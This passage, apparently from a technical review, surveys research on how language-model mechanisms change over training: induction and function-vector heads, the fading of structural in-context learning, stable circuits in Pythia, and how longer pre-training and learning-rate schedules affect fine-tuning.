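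In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average, then measured how well the model learned tasks from ten examples. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, especially in larger models. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads intact did little more harm than disabling random heads.

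The earlier paper measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The two papers partly disagree because they measured different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and function-vector heads, which carry task information, appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

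Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Function vectors may be a better mechanism that replaces induction in these heads, after induction has helped the heads learn it. Or the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention is now split between the two. They point out that disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores also seriously harms performance, which is hard to reconcile with the second explanation. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every head.

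The induction score, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, may also miss some copying. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some important heads in another model, GPT-J, attend to the answers in a prompt's examples, much as induction heads would, but do not show the induction pattern on random repeats. A falling score therefore shows that a head has changed, but not that it has stopped copying in ordinary prompts. One could test whether induction is a stepping stone to function vectors by disabling induction heads during training and checking whether function vectors still form. Yin and Steinhardt leave this test to future work.

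Even if individual heads switch, the model as a whole keeps its induction heads, whose average score levels off or declines slightly. Accuracy on the ten-example tasks rose throughout training in all seven models. In-context learning therefore did not fade here as it did in the image-labelling networks, even in Pythia-70M, which received more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. However, the tasks use real words, so a model could get some answers right by recalling them from its weights. A shift towards the mixture of recall and context (CIWL) seen in the image-labelling networks would not be detectable from accuracy alone.

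### Losing the ability to use a new word

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) did find an ability that fades during training. It tested whether BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words, can identify the part of speech of an unfamiliar word from its context, as most readers can tell that "dax" is a noun in "the dax is florp". The tests used checkpoints of BERT models trained from three different random seeds.

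At each checkpoint, Anand and colleagues used real sentences to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a word's part of speech from the model's internal activity. They then tested it on sentences of the form "the *noun* is *adjective*", replacing the vectors that represent the two words with random ones so that only the rest of the sentence could indicate their parts of speech. Accuracy rose early in the model's training and then fell to chance. They call the lost ability *structural in-context learning* and also saw it fade in Pythia-1.4B.

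With familiar words, context remained useful for much longer. Its benefit, measured as the difference between a probe on layer 7 and one on the word vectors alone, shrank to almost nothing, but more slowly for rare words. In sentences with swapped words, such as "the happy is dog", position suggests that "happy" is a noun. Over time, the models' internal activity reflected each word's usual part of speech more and its position less.

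This is fairly good evidence that one strategy replaced another, although a probe shows only what information is available inside a model, not whether the model uses it. The loss of structural in-context learning may have a narrower cause. Early in training, the vectors for real words are still nearly random, so a random vector resembles the later layers' usual input. Once training has organised the word vectors, a random one no longer resembles that input. The model may still be able to infer a part of speech from context, but only for words whose vectors are similar to the ones it learned.

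Anand and colleagues' remedy builds on *active forgetting*, which resets all the word vectors at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, so that the later layers can never rely on what the vectors contain. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, this preserved structural in-context learning almost perfectly but stopped the models from memorising useful facts about words. The researchers therefore tried *temporary forgetting*, in which the resets stop after a chosen number of steps. With suitable settings, the models memorised common words and still handled new ones from context. A penalty on the squared weights, which had preserved in-context learning in the image-labelling experiments, did not have this effect.

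Temporary forgetting also shows path dependence. Once the resets stop, the model trains on the same objective as an ordinary model, yet it ends the run with a different ability. The objective alone would not explain this difference, though much longer training might remove it.

Anand and colleagues also adapted the method for an already trained model, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, giving about 10 per cent of the tokens random vectors and restoring the original vectors after each step. The model became much better at a simple logic task with unfamiliar words, while ordinary fine-tuning did not help. It is not yet known whether this would work when pre-training a large model.

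### The same algorithm with different parts

The strongest evidence for stability comes from Tigges and colleagues, who traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. For each of four simple tasks, they searched across checkpoints for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

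In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". At the end of training, some attention heads detect that one name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to *name-mover* heads, which attend to the other name and copy it. Another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much performance on this task depended on each step of the algorithm. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer. These shares stayed stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

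The heads that carried out the steps did change. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helps continue sequences such as days of the week, lost this function near the end of training as a different head took it over. Performance hardly changed. In these cases the network replaced parts of a mechanism but kept the algorithm.

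How long a finding remains valid therefore depends on how specific it is. In Pythia-160M, a description of the name-copying algorithm was accurate for nearly the whole run, from a few billion tokens to 300 billion, but a claim that a particular head copies the name was true for less than a tenth of it. Anyone planning to disable that head in a later checkpoint would first need to check that it still copies the name.

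The models also learned the tasks in a stable order, each after roughly the same number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, which is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's estimate. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common patterns first, and that all the Pythia models are trained on those patterns equally often because they share a dataset.

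This stability may not extend to harder tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and warn that a more complex task might allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also derived their measures from the finished circuit, so the measures can detect that circuit's algorithm at an earlier checkpoint but could miss a second algorithm contributing alongside it.

Models of different sizes start from different random weights, so their agreement is also weak evidence that the starting weights do not determine the algorithm. But it doesn't show whether two models of the same size would use the same algorithm, or whether different data would change it. The BERT experiments compare random seeds more directly, but they use only three seeds and test an ability instead of tracing a circuit.

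### What longer training does to fine-tuning

Longer pre-training can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, scoring up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, although the loss was fairly small.

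The effect began at about 2.5 trillion tokens in OLMo-1B and did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it only at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but nobody has established that the threshold grows this way.

Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. For small random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ on every parameter, the expected loss rises by about

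$$\tfrac12\gamma^2 \times (\text{sum of the curvatures in all directions}).$$

Higher curvature therefore makes the same amount of noise more harmful. In small models trained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, the harm from a given amount of noise grew steadily with training. At first the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so more training still lowered the loss after adding noise. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and that loss began to rise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern.

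Rofin and colleagues attribute much of this to the decay of the learning rate. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 and measured how far the main directions of its internal activity rotated. The rotation stayed constant through the stable phase, even as the number of tokens grew, and surged when the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting of general abilities increased at the same point. The token count alone can't easily explain these changes, but developers often also change the training data late in a run, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

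The final learning rate cannot explain the whole difference in sensitivity, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small runs and the longer runs were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two accounts may be compatible. One could separate them by varying the number of tokens while keeping the length of the cooldown fixed.

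Experiments by Yano and colleagues are evidence that the schedule matters. Their models with a constant learning rate had a higher loss after pre-training but did better after fine-tuning, by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. They searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model, so the advantage does not come from a rate that happened to suit one schedule. The gain at 1 billion parameters is too small to mean much alone, but they found an effect in the same direction when they added mid-training and when they trained on 2 trillion tokens.

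How much a model forgets also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same training loss, higher rates caused more forgetting and larger rotations. Near the start of fine-tuning, the rotation grows in proportion to the length of a step, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Several large steps therefore rotate the model further than many small steps that reduce the loss by the same amount.

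They reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network that began with features from an earlier task. A small learning rate kept those features, while a large one erased many that the new task did not need. The learning rate has the same effect in the toy model and the language models, which makes the explanation more credible, but the similarity does not extend to which solution is optimal.

A description of a pre-trained model may therefore become less accurate after fine-tuning, particularly if fine-tuning uses a high learning rate or starts from a checkpoint after the cooldown. Rofin and colleagues measured the rotation of the model's activity as a whole, so their results do not show which circuits survive. An algorithm might remain intact while the directions that represent its inputs rotate, as happened during Pythia's pre-training. A monitoring tool that reads a fixed direction could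 then fail.
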